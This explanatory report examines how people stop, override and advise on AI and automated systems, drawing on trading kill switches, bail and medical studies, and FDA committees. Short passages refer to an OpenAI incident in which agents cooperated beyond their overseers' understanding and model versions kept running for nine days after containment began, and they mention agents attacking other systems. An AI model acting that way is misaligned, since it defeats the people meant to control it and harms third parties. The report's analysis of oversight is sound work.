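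Hazardous industries give workers a similar power, usually called stop-work authority. The US Department of Energy's safety rule allows contractors' workers to stop work when they discover an imminent danger or another serious hazard, provided they act responsibly and follow the site's procedures. Oil and gas companies in US federal waters must give everyone on an offshore facility the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Both rules let workers act on a visible danger before anyone has worked out its cause.

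### Kill switches in algorithmic trading

Automated trading systems can lose large sums before staff have time to meet and decide what to do. Knight Capital, a US broker, began using new order-routing software on 1 August 2012, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran obsolete code and sent out large numbers of unwanted orders. In its 2013 order against the firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

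Before trading opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. It also had no supervisory procedures to guide staff once the trouble began. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. The firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. An operator who halts a system before trying to diagnose it avoids this kind of mistake, provided the halt itself is safe.

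A US rule already in force in 2012 required brokers with market access to block orders above preset financial limits and to keep direct and exclusive control of the safeguards that did this. It did not require anyone in a particular job to have a kill switch, a means of cancelling all open orders at once. The European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, require a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm's compliance staff must have direct access to this function or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

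The European rules also require the trader in charge of each algorithm, and risk staff who do not report to that trader, to monitor it in real time. The person who profits from an algorithm is therefore never the only one who can see that it has gone wrong. Alerts must reach both the trader and the risk staff within five seconds of the relevant event. Exchanges must also have their own kill switch, partly for cases in which a firm's systems fail and it can't cancel its orders itself.

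A trading kill switch cancels pending orders but can't reverse completed trades. When Knight Capital's system stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy. Stopping an AI agent likewise doesn't undo an email it has sent or a password it has copied, so the people who stop it also need a way to find out what it did.

### How many people should be able to stop a system

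Several people with stop authority will catch more problems than one, but they will also halt more safe runs. Suppose that each of five people misses 40 per cent of real problems and wrongly halts 2 per cent of safe runs, and that any one of them can stop the system. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five miss a problem is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them halts a safe run is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent.

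If the five always judge alike, because they watch the same screen or defer to the same senior colleague, they do no better than one person, missing 40 per cent of problems and wrongly halting 2 per cent of safe runs. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 runs, of which 10 have a real problem. In the third row, the five judge alike in half of the runs and independently in the rest.

| Arrangement | Problems missed | Safe runs halted | Missed, out of 10 | Needless halts, out of 990 |
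|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 40% | 2% | 4 | 20 |
| Five who always judge alike | 40% | 2% | 4 | 20 |
| Five who judge alike half the time | 20.5% | 5.8% | 2.1 | 57 |
| Five independent people, any of whom can stop | 1% | 9.6% | 0.1 | 95 |
| Five independent people, two of whom must agree | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.9 | 4 |

Giving five independent people the authority to stop the system, instead of one, catches about four more problems and causes 75 more needless halts, or about 19 for each extra problem caught. The change is worthwhile if a missed problem does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless halt. Missing an attack on another company easily does that much harm if a needless halt loses only an hour of testing. In air traffic control, where a halt can itself be dangerous, the change might not be worthwhile.

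Requiring two people to agree does better on both measures than relying on one, but someone then has to find and persuade a colleague while the system keeps running. At Knight, five minutes of discussion would have cost about $50 million. A compromise is to let any one person pause the system briefly but require a second person's agreement to extend the pause, which would keep most needless halts short.

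These figures hold only if people remain just as alert when they share the job, but each of the five may leave the decision to the others. If sharing the responsibility made each person miss 80 per cent of problems instead of 40, the group would miss 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, only slightly better than the 40 per cent missed by one person working alone. If each person missed more than about 83 per cent, the group would do worse than that one person. An organisation can reduce this risk by naming one person on each shift who must respond to alerts, while still letting the others stop the system.

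The calculation also assumes that all five see enough of the problem to judge it. At OpenAI, the May team, the responders on 27 June and the responders on 5 July saw different parts of the problem, weeks apart. Giving the later groups a record of what the earlier ones had found would have helped more than giving each group a stop button.

### Who may restart

A reasonable suspicion that something is wrong is enough to justify stopping a system, but restarting it safely requires somebody to know what went wrong and whether the repair has fixed it. The person on call at night may be well placed to stop the system but unable to judge whether it is safe to restart. If that person also had to justify the restart, they might hesitate to stop the system at all.

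The US offshore rules separate the power to stop work from the power to restart it. Anyone on the facility may stop dangerous work, but the person with ultimate work authority there must decide that the danger has passed before it can resume. The company must record that decision in writing. Because a worker who stops the job doesn't have to decide when to restart it, a mistaken stop delays work only for as long as this person takes to check.

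A 1983 incident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey illustrates the danger of restarting too quickly. On 22 February, the automatic shutdown system failed, but an operator shut the reactor down by hand so soon afterwards that nobody noticed the failure. The plant restarted, and on 25 February the automatic system failed again and operators had to intervene by hand. Staff discovered the first failure only when they checked the records after the second. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked plants to review every unplanned shutdown before restarting and to specify who was responsible for the review.

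OpenAI's restart on 7 July resembles the first restart at Salem. Staff had repaired the faults they knew about, but the people in charge had not understood how the agents were cooperating. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve its restoration. The person who approves a restart should be able to see reports of earlier incidents and should not be responsible for the schedule that the halt is delaying. A deadline and a right of appeal would guard against overcaution, as they would for a blocked launch.

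OpenAI divides the powers differently in its monitoring of models that work on long tasks. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users know what they asked for, so they can often recognise a false alarm. But they also want the task finished, and may not be able to tell whether the model's next step would harm somebody else. This arrangement therefore works better when mistakes affect only the user's files than when the agent can reach other people's systems.

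Some restarts need no decision. When the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes and then resume, unless the fall comes near the close. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite such market halts as stops that people agree on in advance, while everyone is calm. The pause works because it gives traders time to think. A faulty AI system will still be faulty after 15 minutes, so a timer alone is not a sound basis for restarting it.

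### Stop authority that nobody uses

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They ask developers to publish whether anyone has used theirs or tested it under independent observation, and to say so if neither has happened. They don't treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may mean either that operators are vigilant or that the system reaches them in poor condition.

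Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority in April 2010. When a pressure test gave abnormal readings, the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out later that day, killing 11 people. The authority to stop did not help because the crew had persuaded themselves that the well was safe. Elsewhere, operators may recognise the danger but hesitate because a halt is expensive and they expect to be blamed if it proves unnecessary.

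Regulators can hesitate too. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers over the bank, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. The longer an organisation goes without using its strongest power, the more unusual the first use will seem, and the more certainty people may demand before they act.

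Real emergencies are usually too rare to give people practice. If a company has one every two years and five people share the on-call duty equally, each of them will face one about every ten years. Reactor operators in the United States therefore must pass an operating test every year, usually in a simulator, where they have to recognise an emergency and shut the plant down. An AI developer could hold unannounced drills on real research workloads, time how long staff take to decide on a halt, and then check whether anything is still running. OpenAI needed such a check in July 2026, when nine days passed between the start of containment and the shutdown of the last known version of the models.

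## Domain experts who can override the AI in single cases

Domain experts such as radiologists, judges and hiring managers often can't stop a system but can override it in single cases. They sometimes override it when it is right. Because a good system is right most of the time, an expert has far more chances to overrule a correct output than to fix a mistake.

### How accurate an expert has to be

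Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Experts review them all, correcting 60 per cent of the errors and reversing 5 per cent of the correct decisions. They fix 30 errors but add 47 or 48 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to about 68. A hospital that counted only the fixed errors would consider the review a success.

The review leaves the total number of errors unchanged if the experts wrongly reverse 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or 3.2 per cent. More generally, if the AI's error rate is e and the experts correct a share c of its errors, the review reduces errors only if the experts wrongly reverse less than ce/(1−e) of its correct decisions. This limit falls as the AI improves. If the AI made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the experts still caught 60 per cent of them, the limit would be 0.6 per cent.

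These figures treat all errors as equally harmful. If most of the errors the experts repair are missed bleeds and most of those they add are false alarms, 68 errors may do less harm than 50. In this example, the review is worthwhile if a repaired error would have done more than 1.6 times as much harm as an added one.

An organisation can also choose which cases the experts may override. Suppose a warning system flags 100 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. The experts are as accurate as before but may override only the flagged cases.

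| Arrangement | AI errors left | Correct decisions reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Experts may override any case | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Experts may override only the 100 flagged cases | 29 | 3.25 | about 32 |

When experts may override any of the AI's decisions, only 39 per cent of their overrides are right. When they may override only flagged cases, 87 per cent are right, because the AI is wrong in more than a third of those cases. However, nobody can then correct the AI's 15 errors in the other 900 cases.

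Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who detect an AI's errors from those who achieve synergy, meaning that the human and the AI together do better than either alone. The experts who can override the AI in any case detect errors well, but the hospital does worse with them than it would have done with the AI alone.

### Hiring managers, bail judges and child-welfare staff

The best-known field studies predate the use of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In these studies, experts received a score or a recommendation and could override it.

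Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs, at different times across 131 locations. Once locations began using the test, new workers stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers who faced similar groups of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which suggests that the exceptions were not generally based on useful knowledge about the applicants. Length of stay is a narrow measure, though, and a manager who preferred talented but restless people would look worse on it.

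Bail decisions allow a closer test of overrides because the law gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the release recommendations and 54 per cent of the detention recommendations.

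Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigned judges to cases almost at random, so lenient judges released the kind of people strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used those releases to estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges did not score badly just for being stricter or more lenient.

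On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance.

The most encouraging early evidence comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, hotline staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which calls to investigate. They needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-risk calls without an investigation. The fault corrupted some of the inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the staff had done.

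Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. They were probably responding to real danger, because the social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low and in 15 per cent of the others. Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake.

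### Radiologists and the wider experimental record

Agarwal and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk about it by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team took part. The AI beat 78 per cent of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the AI too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls "automation neglect". The predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but hurt when the AI was unsure. Angelova and colleagues, summarising a 2023 version of the work, add that the predictions helped on average only when radiologists also received contextual information.

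*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

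The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

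This should concern organisations that rely on overrides because their AI is good. The better the AI is compared with the expert, the less likely the expert is to improve on it. However, many of the participants were students or online workers, so the averages may understate what specialists can do.

### Trials with language models

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' (2024) *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 US physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to an LLM. The median score was 76 per cent with the LLM and 74 per cent without it, not a significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access could choose how much of its advice to use, and they evidently missed much of the benefit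 it could have given them.

Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM-based assistant that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

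The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so using its answers automatically would have been better still. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. That is an error rate of 10.4 per cent in those 644 cases, and they needed a rate of 4.8 per cent to match CORA's overall accuracy. The test put the physicians at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had no patient to examine and so had no information about the case that CORA lacked.

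Clinics are a better place to test whether such knowledge matters. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma drafted a care plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

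The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and said that the LLM had improved care in 95 per cent of visits. The physicians saw little or no improvement. The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, so their right to reject advice did little to filter out the unhelpful recommendations.

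*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya that randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an LLM built into their records system. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the LLM group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the LLM, but the difference was not statistically significant.

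An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the LLM issued its most serious alert. The panel considered about 92 per cent of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel judged 71.6 per cent of these responses unjustified. Since it rated only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate, most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to follow sound advice.

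That figure may be unfair to the clinicians, because they had met the patients and the panel presumably worked from records. In the Nigerian study, academic physicians who read a selection of the notes clearly preferred the plans revised with the LLM's help, but the physicians who had examined the same patients did not. An earlier study at the same Kenyan clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the LLM, but the later trial suggests that any benefit to patients over two weeks is small.

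In the earlier studies, a hotline worker could compare a score of 12 with the family's file, but a physician now has to assess a written argument that may be persuasive but wrong. In the Kenyan and dermatology studies, much of the loss also came from clinicians not following good advice. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o and CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, both of which are now old models. With a more accurate model, the same clinicians would have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they could wrongly override.

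### Why some overrides help and others do harm

Experts add most when they have relevant information that the AI lacks. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, so seniority would have been a poor way to choose who may override the algorithm. In Allegheny County, faulty software garbled some facts, but staff could still find the correct ones in the original records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people trained with the tool would do as well.

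Feedback can make such knowledge more reliable, but many experts see only part of the results. A judge learns when a released defendant commits a crime, but never learns whether a detained one would have behaved well. A hiring manager rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Striking cases can then influence their decisions too much. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

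Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The experimenters gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital. They do suggest that experts who correct 60 per cent of an AI's errors, as in the arithmetic above, are doing well.

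Training alone does not remove experts' tendency to follow wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received ChatGPT-4o advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than those who received unaltered advice, even though consulting it was voluntary.

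People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Citations can mislead, even though they should make checking easier. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 92 per cent of cases if they thought that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 35 per cent if they thought that a source did. This comparison rests on just 48 decisions, but the difference is large.

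Deference may be weaker in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who hadn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, but the assessments may also have had little effect on their decisions. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found few harmful changes when primary care physicians reviewed an AI's suggestions, though only nine physicians took part. One of them rejected a thyroid drug that the AI had recommended before tests confirmed the diagnosis.

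Workload limits how much experts can check. Five minutes on each of 1,000 cases takes 83 hours. If experts spent those 83 hours on 100 flagged cases instead, they would have 50 minutes for each. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes, which may explain some of their poor overrides.

Experts also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends. Whoever writes the recommendations therefore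 gains some of the real authority over bail, even though the judge keeps the formal authority.

Public pressure doesn't necessarily improve experts' decisions about when to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct changed little, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards.

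### What organisations can do to improve overrides

Explaining the AI's output is a popular remedy, but it has a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference across their experiments. *From model failure to system harm* describes a trial of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and highlighting the parts of the image behind the AI's answer gave no significant protection.

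A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic-light rating of each answer based on the judgement of three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. Errors were also far more common than they should be in a working system, where most of the warnings might be false because there are fewer errors to catch.

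Rajpurkar instead proposes that the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and clinicians decide the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend giving the human and the AI the parts of a task that each does better, but only three of their 106 experiments used a fixed division. In those three, the combination did slightly better on average than the human or the AI alone, though the difference was not significant.

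This arrangement then depends on how well the organisation can identify the doubtful cases. In the test of the commercial bleed detector, at least one of the five checking models disagreed with it on 45 per cent of the scans, and the detector was wrong in 35 per cent of those. The flagged cases in the arithmetic example had the same error rate, but here a radiologist would have more than four times as many to review. The flags would also miss the errors that all five models shared with the detector.

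An organisation could reserve the right to override for the people who use it well. The bail study supports this in principle, since a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. A hospital with fewer cases and slower feedback would find it harder still. The hospital could more easily learn which kinds of override tend to be right by recording the reason for each one and checking a sample against later results.

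Clinicians may also need encouragement to act on advice they have already seen. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* reports that the share of serious alerts left unresolved by clinicians at the Kenyan clinics fell to 20 per cent after the company began actively promoting the LLM. This promotion helps when the advice is good, but if the AI later deteriorates, staff may have learned to follow bad advice.

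### Deciding compared with advising

Most of these studies compare an expert who has the final say with automatic use of the AI, or with an expert who has no AI. They show whether human discretion improves on the machine, but not whether an expert should decide or advise. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups of experts the same cases and information, make one group's decisions final, and pass the other group's recommendations to another person to decide. None of the studies above did this. The Amsterdam experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof compared advice with delegation, but its participants chose between abstract projects, without AI.

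Some studies treat the expert's view as one input to a joint decision. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, clinicians stated how confident they were that a fetus lacked the structure that connects the two halves of the brain. A formula then combined their answer with the AI's, giving junior clinicians a weight of 30 per cent and senior clinicians 50 per cent. With senior clinicians, the combination was right in 98.1 per cent of cases from outside hospitals, compared with 96.8 per cent for the clinicians alone. No clinicians in the study saw the AI's answer and then decided for themselves, so we can't tell from it whether the formula is better than an override.

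The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar result on a larger scale. Researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. An override loses this advantage when it replaces the AI's answer with a single person's. But combining several opinions takes time, and a formula that combines them can't easily account for a fact that only one clinician knows.

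The evidence also covers a narrow range of outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes, and rarely tested accountability. A study that scores each answer as right or wrong can't show whether experts with the final say prepare more carefully than advisers, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, or whether they notice patterns that lead the organisation to repair the AI.

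Superiors can limit experts' power to override an AI by reversing their decisions, as happened in US immigration detention. Officers used a risk tool that recommended either release or detention. In June 2017, it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers then became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and that supervisors counteracted even this small increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

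## Domain experts in decisions about the whole system

A doctor who overrides an AI's output decides a single case. Decisions about the whole system include whether a hospital should use the AI at all, or whether a chatbot should offer a new kind of conversation. Organisations usually ask domain experts only for advice on these decisions, but in a few fields the rules require a specialist's signature first. Medicine has used both arrangements for decades, so its records are much better than those of AI companies.

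### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Before the FDA decides on a drug or medical device, it can consult an advisory committee, a panel of mostly outside doctors and scientists. The members hear from the company and FDA staff, discuss the evidence in public and usually take a vote, which the FDA doesn't have to follow.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which an advisory committee voted. Most of the votes, 271, concerned the first approval of a product, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. The FDA's final action went against the committee in 22 per cent of cases, or about 83. In three-quarters of these, the FDA made a stricter decision after a favourable vote, and in the rest it made a more lenient one after an unfavourable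 vote. It disagreed more often with divided committees than with united ones.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of the votes that they could compare. But when the FDA and a committee disagreed, the FDA was usually more lenient, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The main reason for the difference appears to be that Zhang and colleagues followed each decision for only a year. Daval and colleagues' counts for new drugs after one year are quite different from their counts by November 2022.

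| Disagreement over a new drug | After one year | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After a year, the FDA had been stricter in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73 per cent, which is close to the earlier study's figure. By November 2022, it had been more lenient in 20 of 25. The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced. An unfavourable vote is often followed by a delay rather than a final refusal. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because drugs with weak evidence often need another trial.

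A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence of influence. In the one-year figures, committees supported 69 per cent of new drugs and the FDA approved 63 per cent. They agreed 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent if they had decided independently. The committees may have persuaded the FDA, or both may have read the same evidence in the same way. Daval and colleagues add a third possibility, that the FDA sometimes arranges a committee to favour the decision it already wants.

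The FDA can also avoid advice by not asking for it. Its drug advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of newly approved drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. According to RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*, the researchers behind that study asked whether the FDA had stable, transparent criteria for choosing which drugs to refer. After a committee voted against a drug, the FDA rarely reconvened it before approving the drug on newer evidence. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this as a way to manage reputational risk. That may be right, but counts of votes and meetings can't show the FDA's motives.

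### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling its advisers is aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Only one of its two large trials appeared to show slower mental decline at the high dose. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

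The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, a route it had not asked the committee to consider. This route lets the FDA rely on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, the measure was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three committee members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

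The committee's public vote still gave doctors and insurers a reason to doubt the approval. In 2022, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug. Medicare had real power over the drug's sales, though, and might have reached the same view of aducanumab's trial results without the committee. Two later drugs that remove amyloid modestly slowed decline in their trials, which makes the FDA's reasoning look better than it did in 2021 but doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

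### Boards that watch clinical trials

Some of the confusion over aducanumab arose because Biogen had stopped both trials early, in March 2019, after an independent committee's interim analysis suggested that they were unlikely to succeed. Fuller data later made one of them look positive. Many large trials have such a committee, usually called a data and safety monitoring board. It consists of doctors who specialise in the disease, a statistician and sometimes an ethicist, none of whom runs the trial.

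In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is receiving the drug. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) normally doesn't see results by treatment group. A separate statistician prepares those results for the board, which discusses them in a closed session. The board then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor or a steering committee of the trial's lead researchers decides.

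The board usually agrees on its stopping rules before it sees any results, because repeated looks at the data make a false positive more likely. If a drug has no effect and the board tests for an effect five times, each time with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent. One common method, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, keeps the overall chance at 5 per cent by requiring much stronger evidence early on. At the first of five looks, the result must be one that chance would produce in only about 1 in 200,000 trials. At the fifth, the threshold is about 1 in 25. A board may still recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence.

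In December 2006, the board for a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer was developing, found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. The trial's roughly 15,000 patients were split evenly between the two groups. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials. The board recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended it on the day it received the advice, although torcetrapib was one of its most important experimental drugs.

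Boards have more authority in practice than their advisory role gives them, because the sponsor has given up access to the information it would need to dispute their advice. A sponsor that wants to reject the advice may have to look at the unblinded results, which can damage the trial's credibility. US rules also require a sponsor to end a study once it determines that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, and a written warning from the board would be damaging evidence in court. Sponsors seem to reject advice rarely, but they don't have to publish every recommendation, so nobody knows how often this happens.

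Boards can occasionally use publicity too. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79 per cent effective in a US trial. The monitoring board had no right to approve the company's press releases, but it complained to the company and to federal health officials that the figure might rest on outdated data. A federal institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca published a figure of 76 per cent two days later.

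### OpenAI's expert councils

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers who would advise the company on mental health and healthy interactions with AI, including for teenagers. These advisers had no exclusive information and no public vote, and the company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". On the day the council was announced in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to verified adults.

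OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, after telling members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. All eight members objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", a reference to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

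The second warning was well founded. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let in up to 12 million of them. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. It shelved the feature indefinitely later that month.

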